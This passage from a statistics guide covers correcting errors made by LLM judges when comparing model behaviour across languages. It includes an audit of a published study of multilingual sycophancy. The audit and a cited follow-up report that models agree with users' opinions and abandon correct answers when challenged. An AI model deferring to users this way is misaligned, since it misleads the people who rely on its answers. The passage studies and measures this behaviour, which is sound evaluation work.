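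Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's error rates can change, for example with the length or style of the answers. They suggest estimating separate error rates for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones.

The comparison also favoured prediction-powered inference because the validation and test documents came from the same collection, so the labeled documents were representative of each language's texts.

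Whether a team can pool error rates also depends on why they differ. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of LLM judges that compare successive versions of an AI agent, separates two causes. In the first, the judge treats the same kind of result alike for every version, but its overall error rates differ because the versions succeed at different tasks. In the second, the judge treats the same kind of result differently depending on which version produced it.

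The distinction also applies to languages. In the earlier example of explicit and hedged agreement, the scorer's sensitivity differed between English and Japanese only because Japanese answers were hedged more often. A team could then pool the labels from both languages if it corrected explicit and hedged answers separately, but somebody would have to read every answer to sort them. Sorting is easier with a feature that a program can measure, such as length. If the scorer also misses more agreement in Japanese among answers of the same kind, the team needs separate error rates for each language.

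### Regression with mislabeled answers

Comparing two corrected rates is enough when the two sets of answers differ only in language, but often they differ in other ways too. For example, the team may have discarded more off-topic answers about immigration in Persian than in English, so the remaining answers cover a different mix of topics in each language. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much more often answers in one language agree when topic, model and prompt wording are the same. If the regression uses the scorer's uncorrected labels, its estimate will reflect the scorer's errors.

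*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) shows that even an accurate classifier can bias a regression. Google's Perspective classifier identified toxic comments on news sites with 92% accuracy, but it was more likely to mislabel comments as toxic if they mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. A regression using its labels found that toxic comments received slightly fewer likes, but a regression using human labels of the same comments found no such relationship. Of the 48 studies using text classifiers that the paper reviews, most reported accuracy measures, but only one corrected its results for labeling errors.

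#### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend the idea behind prediction-powered inference to regression. Their method, design-based supervised learning, gives every answer a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability that raters read the answer

The second part applies only to answers that raters have read, and every other answer keeps its predicted label. In the simplest version, the predicted label is the scorer's label, which is 1 for "agree" and 0 for anything else. Suppose raters read a random 10% of the Swahili answers. If the scorer wrongly labeled one of these "agree", its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.10 = −9. If the scorer missed one that agrees, its corrected value is 0 + (1 − 0) / 0.10 = 10. These values fall far outside the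 range of 0 to 1 because each answer that raters read stands for ten, including nine that nobody checked.

The team then runs the regression on the corrected values instead of the scorer's labels. If language is the only explanatory variable, this gives the same result as running prediction-powered inference separately in each language.

In the full method, a statistical model predicts the human label from the scorer's label and other information, such as language and topic. The program divides the answers into groups, often five, and predicts the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so an answer's human label never influences the prediction for that answer.

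In large samples, the method gives unbiased results no matter how biased the scorer is, even if the scorer's errors differ between languages. The team only needs to know each answer's probability of being read by a rater, and no probability can be zero. The probabilities can differ, so raters can read 5% of the English answers and 20% of the Swahili ones. But if raters read only answers that the scorer labeled "refuse", the method can't correct for refusals the scorer missed.

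Egami and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning on 10,000 bills from the US Congress. They estimated how a bill's chance of concerning the economy depended on its sponsor's party, chamber and ideology. GPT-3 labeled the topics with 68% accuracy when half the bills concerned the economy. Only design-based supervised learning and the use of human labels alone gave estimates with little bias and reliable confidence intervals. The typical error was 14% smaller with design-based supervised learning than with human labels alone, and 31% smaller when examples were added to the prompt to improve GPT-3's labels.

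The gain is smaller when the scorer is poor. In a test on misinformation, where a language model was 78% accurate, the method reduced the typical error from 5.0 points with 100 human labels alone to 4.3. In a test on toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, it reduced the error only from 5.0 to 4.9. Using the model's toxicity labels without correction gave an error of 35 points.

#### Modeling the errors

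TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose another method, maximum likelihood adjustment, which estimates two equations together. The first predicts how often answers agree from language and other variables. The second predicts how often the scorer labels an answer "agree" from whether the answer really agrees and any variable that affects the scorer's errors, such as language.

When raters have read an answer, both labels are available. For any other answer, the method includes both possible stances, weighted by their probabilities as in the measured-rate formula. The program searches for the true rates and error rates that make all the observed labels most probable.

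In one simulation, a classifier was 73% accurate and its errors were correlated with one of the explanatory variables. Estimates were badly biased when the labels were uncorrected, and also when the correction used only the classifier's overall error rates, which is similar to pooling error rates over languages. Of the corrections tested, only maximum likelihood adjustment gave the right answer on average, but it was not much more precise than human labels alone unless the dataset was large. In a related simulation, its confidence intervals became unreliable when there were few human labels.

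Maximum likelihood adjustment works only if the equation for the errors is right. Leaving language out of that equation assumes equal error rates in every language, which makes the correction a pooled one. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend testing whether adding a variable improves the equation, but a small validation sample can easily fail to detect a difference that matters, as with specificity in the example above. A team comparing languages should therefore include language whatever the test shows. If the team draws its own random validation sample, design-based supervised learning is safer because it makes no assumption about the errors. Maximum likelihood adjustment remains useful when the team has human labels from earlier researchers and does not know how they chose which answers to label.

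### Dividing the labeling budget

Dividing human labels equally among languages is a reasonable default, but a team can often do better by labeling more answers in the languages where the scorer is less reliable. To estimate one overall average across several groups, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, show that it is best to give each group labels in proportion to its share of all answers multiplied by the standard deviation of the scorer's errors in that group. For the gap between two languages, both rates count equally however many answers each language has, so the labels should be divided in proportion to the standard deviations alone.

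Suppose the scorer mislabels 2% of English answers and 18% of Swahili ones, with false positives and missed answers equally common. The standard deviations of the scoring error are √0.02 = 0.14 and √0.18 = 0.42, so Swahili should receive three times as many human labels as English. With 400 labels, that is 100 in English and 300 in Swahili. The human labels contribute a margin of error of 5.5 points to the corrected gap, compared with 6.2 for an equal split. An equal split would need 500 labels to reach the same margin.

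The best division of labels changes if the team compares several languages only with English, because an error in the English rate then affects every comparison. With nine other languages and a scorer equally reliable in all ten, English should receive three times (the square root of nine) as many labels as each of the others. With 1,200 labels, that is 300 in English and 100 in each other language.

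These calculations depend on error rates that the team does not know until it has labels, and a small pilot can give misleading estimates of them. In the example with 2% and 18% errors, a pilot of ten answers per language would find no errors in English 82% of the time, and the formula would then assign English no further labels. The pilot would find no errors in Swahili 14% of the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites research showing that dividing labels based on a small pilot can be less efficient than dividing them equally. Setting a minimum number of labels for every group is a simple safeguard, and the procedure in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes one.

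Another option is to estimate the scorer's reliability from its own confidence. Fisch and colleagues did this when dividing answers into groups by the scorer's predictions. In a test on summaries in several languages, 300 human ratings combined with the scorer's predictions were about as informative as 600 human ratings alone. Misleading confidence makes the division less efficient but does not bias the result. But in a comparison of languages, overconfidence in Swahili would shift human ratings to other languages, even though Swahili is where they are most needed.

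The same reasoning applies within a language. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) grouped answers by an automatic score. In each of the five lowest-scoring groups for one question-answering system, human raters gave every answer the same label, so reading more answers from those groups would have added almost no information.

Dividing the labels unequally usually brings only modest savings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considered a judge that predicted human ratings very well in one group and hardly at all in another. Dividing the labels accordingly reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. A team with no good information about its scorer therefore loses little by dividing its labels equally.

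A study of many languages may have too few labels to correct the rate precisely in any of them. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, propose correcting each group's rate and then moving it part of the way back towards the scorer's own estimate. The method uses data from all groups to decide how far to move each rate, which reduces the average error over many groups. But *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that the method can make conclusions about any single group unreliable. If the scorer is accurate in most languages but misses half the refusals in Telugu, the method may move the Telugu rate back towards the scorer's wrong figure.

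## Auditing a published result on language and sycophancy

A reader can often test a published language gap using only the numbers in the paper. For example, Aldahlawi and colleagues give the number of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers for every model and language in their study of sycophancy. They conclude that the language of a prompt influences how readily a model agrees with the user. Their evidence is strong for some languages but weak for others.

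### The design

The researchers started with 353 tweeted opinions on abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism. In each prompt, the user attributed an opinion to a friend, asked for the model's stance, and ended with the options "agree/disagree/neutral". GPT-4o translated the prompts from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all fast and inexpensive models from 2024, then answered every prompt in all six languages. GPT-4o also scored the answers.

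Two annotators checked 50 English and 50 Arabic answers and agreed with the scorer on all of them. No native speaker checked the labels for the other four languages. The researchers reviewed them through Google Translate and assumed errors were rare.

That assumption is reasonable, because offering the three options makes the answers easy to score. All five answers printed in the paper state their stance in the first sentence, for example "Disagree" or "I aim to remain neutral". A scorer needs little Spanish or French to recognise such statements.

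Two features of the scorer's instructions could still cause errors. First, the scorer saw each answer but not the opinion it responded to. An answer that only says abortion should be legal agrees with some of the opinions and disagrees with others, so the scorer would have to guess. Second, the labeled examples differed by language. The only Spanish example was an "agree", the only French and Arabic ones were "disagree", and there was none in Portuguese. The Spanish example can't have had a strong effect, since the scorer labeled only 14 of Claude's 353 Spanish answers "agree" and 118 "disagree".

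### How much scorer error would erase each gap

The table shows how much more often each model agreed in each language than in English, in percentage points.

| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +17.6 | +24.6 | +27.5 |
| Chinese | +5.1 | +31.7 | 0.0 |
| French | +8.8 | +32.3 | −0.3 |
| Portuguese | +2.5 | −9.1 | −7.4 |
| Spanish | +0.8 | +23.8 | +6.8 |

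If the English labels are correct, each figure is also the net error that would account for the whole gap. Net error is false positives minus missed answers, as a share of all answers in that language.

GPT-4o mini agreed in 160 of 353 Arabic answers and 63 of 353 English ones, a gap of 27.5 points. Finding no errors in 50 answers from each language rules out an error rate above 5.8% in either. In the worst case, both error rates are 5.8%, every Arabic error is a false "agree", and every English error is a missed "agree". Those errors would account for 11.6 points of the gap and leave 15.9. The margin of sampling error is about 6.6 points, so the remaining gap would still be clear.

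The checked answers probably came from all three models, which raises the upper bound on each model's error rate. If 17 of the 50 answers in each language were from GPT-4o mini, its highest plausible error rate rises to 16%, and errors at that rate in both languages could together erase the gap. But if the error rates in the two languages added up to 27.5 points, all 34 answers would be labeled correctly less than 1% of the time, however the errors were divided between the languages. Scorer error therefore almost certainly does not explain the whole Arabic gap for GPT-4o mini, unless the annotators saw the scorer's labels first and deferred to them.

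The Spanish gap for the same model is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o mini was labeled as agreeing in 87 Spanish answers, 24 more than in English, so a net error of 6.8% in the unchecked Spanish labels would erase the gap. If the answers in the two languages are independent, the margin of sampling error is about 6 points, and correcting three false "agree" labels would be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant. A Spanish speaker could check for false "agree" labels by reading the 87 answers.

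The scorer's labels for the other models give some evidence of its Spanish errors. If a scorer does better than chance, its false positive rate can't be higher than the share of answers it labels "agree". It labeled 4.0% of Claude's Spanish answers "agree", so its false positive rate on those answers was at most about 4%. At the same rate, false positives would explain no more than 4 of the 6.8 points for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini's answers may be harder to score. One answer that the scorer labeled neutral calls the opinion "both compelling and debatable", which is easier to mistake for agreement than Claude's plain refusals to take a side.

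Gemini's gaps in Chinese, French and Spanish are also based on unchecked labels, but they are large, at 24 to 32 points. Scoring errors could explain the whole French gap only if the scorer had mislabeled almost a third of the French answers. That is unlikely, because the scorer made no errors in 50 Arabic answers, so these gaps probably reflect real differences in what Gemini wrote. Claude's Spanish gap consists of only three answers, so three scoring errors could explain it.

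The study's significance tests assume that every label is correct and check whether all six languages have the same distribution of stances. They do not distinguish strong gaps from weak ones, because one large difference, such as GPT-4o mini's in Arabic, is enough to produce a tiny p-value even if some of the other languages do not differ at all.

### Agreement in exactly one language

The study also introduces a measure called language-exclusive sycophancy, which counts the opinions a model agrees with in exactly one of the six languages. The reported rates are 10% for Claude, 31% for Gemini and 33% for GPT-4o mini.

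A measure that combines six labels is very sensitive to scorer error. Suppose a model never agrees with anything, but the scorer wrongly labels 3% of its answers "agree", independently in each language. The chance that exactly one of the six labels is "agree" is:

6 × 0.03 × 0.97⁵ = 15.5%

That figure, from a scorer that is 97% accurate, is higher than Claude's reported rate and about half of the other two. Missed answers can also create false cases. If a model agrees with an opinion in both Arabic and Spanish and the scorer recognises 90% of agreeing answers, the scorer will miss exactly one of the two 18% of the time, and the opinion will count as exclusive to the other language.

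The 15.5% figure depends on errors being independent between languages. If some opinions are hard to score in every language, false "agree" labels will tend to occur together, and fewer opinions will have exactly one false label. For example, suppose a tenth of the opinions produce false "agree" labels 30% of the time in each language and the rest never do. The average error rate is still 3%, but only 3.0% of the opinions would count as exclusive. If errors always occurred in all six languages together, no opinions would count as exclusive because of them.

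Claude had 28 exclusive cases in Arabic and between zero and four in each of the other languages. An independent error rate of 3% would produce about nine in every language. Scorer error could explain Claude's results only if it were concentrated in Arabic, one of the two languages that the annotators checked.

A more basic problem is that chance alone can produce a high rate of exclusive agreement, even with perfect labels. A model that agreed at random with 10% of opinions in every language would have a rate of 35%, even though language had no effect on how likely it was to agree. The models in the study gave one answer per prompt at their default settings, so some of their agreement may be random.

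To estimate how much exclusive agreement would occur by chance, a reader can keep the number of "agree" labels in each language fixed and assume the labels fall on opinions at random.

| Model | Exclusive cases reported | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 | 123 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 109 | 115 |
| GPT-4o mini | 118 | 139 |

No model had more exclusive cases than expected by chance. Claude had far fewer, because it tended to agree with the same opinions in several languages. The overall rates are therefore not evidence of an effect beyond the differences in total agreement.

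Aldahlawi and colleagues highlight five opinions that each of the three models agreed with in exactly one language, though not always the same language. They suggest that these cases reflect training data and cultural context. If each model's single-language agreements were spread randomly over the 353 opinions, all three models would share about 3.6 of them by chance, so five is unremarkable.

Studies that use such a measure should report the rate expected by chance alongside it. They should also collect several answers per prompt and count an opinion as exclusive only if the model consistently agrees in one language and consistently does not agree in the others.

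### Translation and missing baselines

Even if every label is correct, the prompts may differ between languages. The paper reports no check of GPT-4o's translations, and the one prompt it prints in all six languages differs between them. The English version refers to hypocrisy in "the fanatical zeal on climate truth". The French and Chinese versions refer to the hypocrisy of climate fanatics, which is an accusation against people. The Arabic version refers to excessive enthusiasm, which is milder. The Spanish version leaves out the question "What is your stance on this?"

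If other Spanish prompts also lack the question, the Spanish gap may come from the prompt rather than the language. In Spanish, GPT-4o mini did not disagree with any of the 353 opinions. The scorer is unlikely to have missed all disagreement, because it found 118 cases in Claude's Spanish answers and 140 in Gemini's. But the missing question can't fully explain GPT-4o mini's result, because the model also never disagreed in Arabic, where the printed prompt includes the question.

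The researchers also deleted stray English characters from the Arabic answers. If a model answered an Arabic prompt with the English word "agree" or "disagree", the deletion could have removed its stance, and annotators who read the edited text would not have noticed.

Agreement is also not always sycophancy. The study counts Claude's agreement that men and women should have equal rights as sycophantic, but Claude would probably have said the same without being told the friend's opinion. A model may also agree with a claim because it lacks the knowledge in that language to correct it.

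In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) used factual multiple-choice questions in six languages to separate sycophancy from lack of knowledge. They asked each question neutrally, then challenged the model's answer, for example by saying that most people disagreed with it. A model that abandons a correct answer has given in to pressure, while one that abandons a wrong answer may never have known the right one.

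Similar totals can therefore have different causes. On a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 65% of trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 31%. The first answer had been wrong in about two thirds of Llama's changes and just under half of GPT-5.4 mini's. Some of this deference was hardly harmful, since 40–45% of the changes from a wrong answer, across the models, led to the correct one.

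Models did not always resist pressure better in the languages where they answered more accurately. On the same test, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 70% of the English questions correctly but abandoned 64% of those correct answers when challenged. In Japanese, it answered 60% correctly and abandoned only 10% of those answers. Judging by accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the model resisted pressure better in English.

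The paper describes no control in which the researchers asked the question again without pressure, so some of the changes in answers may be random. This matters most for wrong answers, many of which may have been guesses. But the answers are letters that a program can compare directly, so the comparison between languages does not depend on a stance scorer.

Most opinions about abortion or atheism have no correct answer to compare with, so the equivalent baseline is the model's stance when nobody has expressed an opinion. A team could ask "What is your stance on the claim that...?" in each language and subtract that rate of agreement from the rate when the prompt includes the friend's opinion. If the scorer has the same error rates on both versions, the subtraction also removes its false positive rate, as it does for a claim and its reverse.

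Without this baseline, GPT-4o mini's 160 agreements in Arabic show only that it endorsed more of these opinions in Arabic than in English, not that it was more sycophantic.

### Bounds without human labels

If nobody can label answers in a language, a team can still calculate which true rates are possible under a stated limit on scorer error. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, give the following bounds:

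lowest true rate = (measured rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity

highest true rate = measured rate / minimum sensitivity

The lowest rate applies if the scorer finds all real agreement and makes as many false positives as the limit allows. The highest applies if it makes no false positives and misses as many agreeing answers as allowed.

If the scorer's sensitivity and specificity are at least 0.95 in both English and Spanish, GPT-4o mini's true rate of agreement is between 20.7% and 25.9% in Spanish and between 13.5% and 18.8% in English. The gap, Spanish minus English, is then between 1.9 and 12.4 points, so the Spanish rate is higher if sampling error is ignored. If the minimum is 0.90 instead, the gap is between −3.6 and 18.7 points, and either language could have the higher rate.

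If sensitivity and specificity are both higher than one minus the measured gap in both languages, the true gap has the same sign as the measured one. For GPT-4o mini, this threshold is 0.93 for Spanish and 0.73 for Arabic. A reader who doubts that the scorer exceeds 0.93 in Spanish should not rely on the Spanish gap.

The limit on the judges' error rates has to come from outside the data, for example from a similar language or an earlier validation study. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that without one, every true rate from 0 to 100% is compatible with the labels, however many judges agree. In their test on toxic text, experts found a true rate of 65%. The bounds calculated using GPT-4's error rates from the same data were 50% and 71%. Adding labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, with their own error rates, did not narrow the range.

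Epidemiologists use a similar rule for ratios. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) shows that errors alone can produce a measured ratio only if sensitivity or the false positive rate differs between the groups by at least that ratio. GPT-4o mini agreed 2.5 times as often in Arabic as in English, so for errors alone to explain the difference, sensitivity or the false positive rate would have to be at least 2.5 times as high in Arabic.

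This rule is of little use for a good scorer because it is too easily satisfied. False positive rates of 1% in English and 3% in Arabic differ by a factor of three, but that difference would add only about 2 points to a gap of 27.5. The bounds in percentage points are more informative here.

### Estimating errors from several scorers

Latent-class models estimate a scorer's error rates without human labels. They treat the true stance as a hidden variable and infer it from the pattern of agreement among several scorers.

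Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, use two tests on two populations. Two scorers can label an answer in four ways: both mark it "agree", neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The four shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers, or six in total. There are also six unknowns, the true rate of "agree" answers in each population and the sensitivity and specificity of each scorer, so the equations have a solution.

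Their example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium. The model estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The study that supplied the sanatorium data had found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of cases among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture.

The method works only if the true rates differ between the populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the two tests make their errors independently.

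Using two languages as the populations would violate the second condition if scorer error depends on language, which is what the team wants to find out. Suppose the true rate of agreement is 30% in language A and 50% in language B. Both scorers have a sensitivity of 0.90, but their false positive rate is 5% in A and 10% in B. The measured rates would be 30.5% and 50%, close to the true ones. The Hui-Walter model would instead estimate 35% and 59%, a gap of 24 points rather than 20, and its output would show no sign of the error.

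A team should therefore apply the method within one language, for example by using two topics on which the model agrees at different rates. Hui and Walter allow such subgroups. The scorers must be equally accurate on both topics, which is more plausible than equal accuracy in two languages but not certain.

With three scorers, one population is enough, because the labels provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for any number of labels. It starts with a guess at each answer's true label, such as the majority vote, and estimates each scorer's error rates from those guesses. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable scorers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

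Independence of errors is the hardest condition for LLM judges to meet. If three judges all mistake the same polite Japanese phrase for agreement, the model used to estimate their accuracy will treat their shared answer as correct and rate them as accurate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

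Asking one judge repeatedly is worse. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven models judged each item ten times. On one of the two datasets, a judge's ten labels contained only as much information as one or two independent labels. A standard latent-class model underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 combinations of judge, dataset and prompt. Its 95% intervals for the false positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels.

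Zhang and Martinez add a parameter for the correlation between repeated labels, which raised the share of intervals containing the human-based false positive rate to 90% on that dataset. The corrected model generally needs at least five labels per item, and it cannot work if a judge gives the same label every time. It therefore cannot correct for a judge that consistently misreads a Swahili idiom, and only someone who reads Swahili can find the error.
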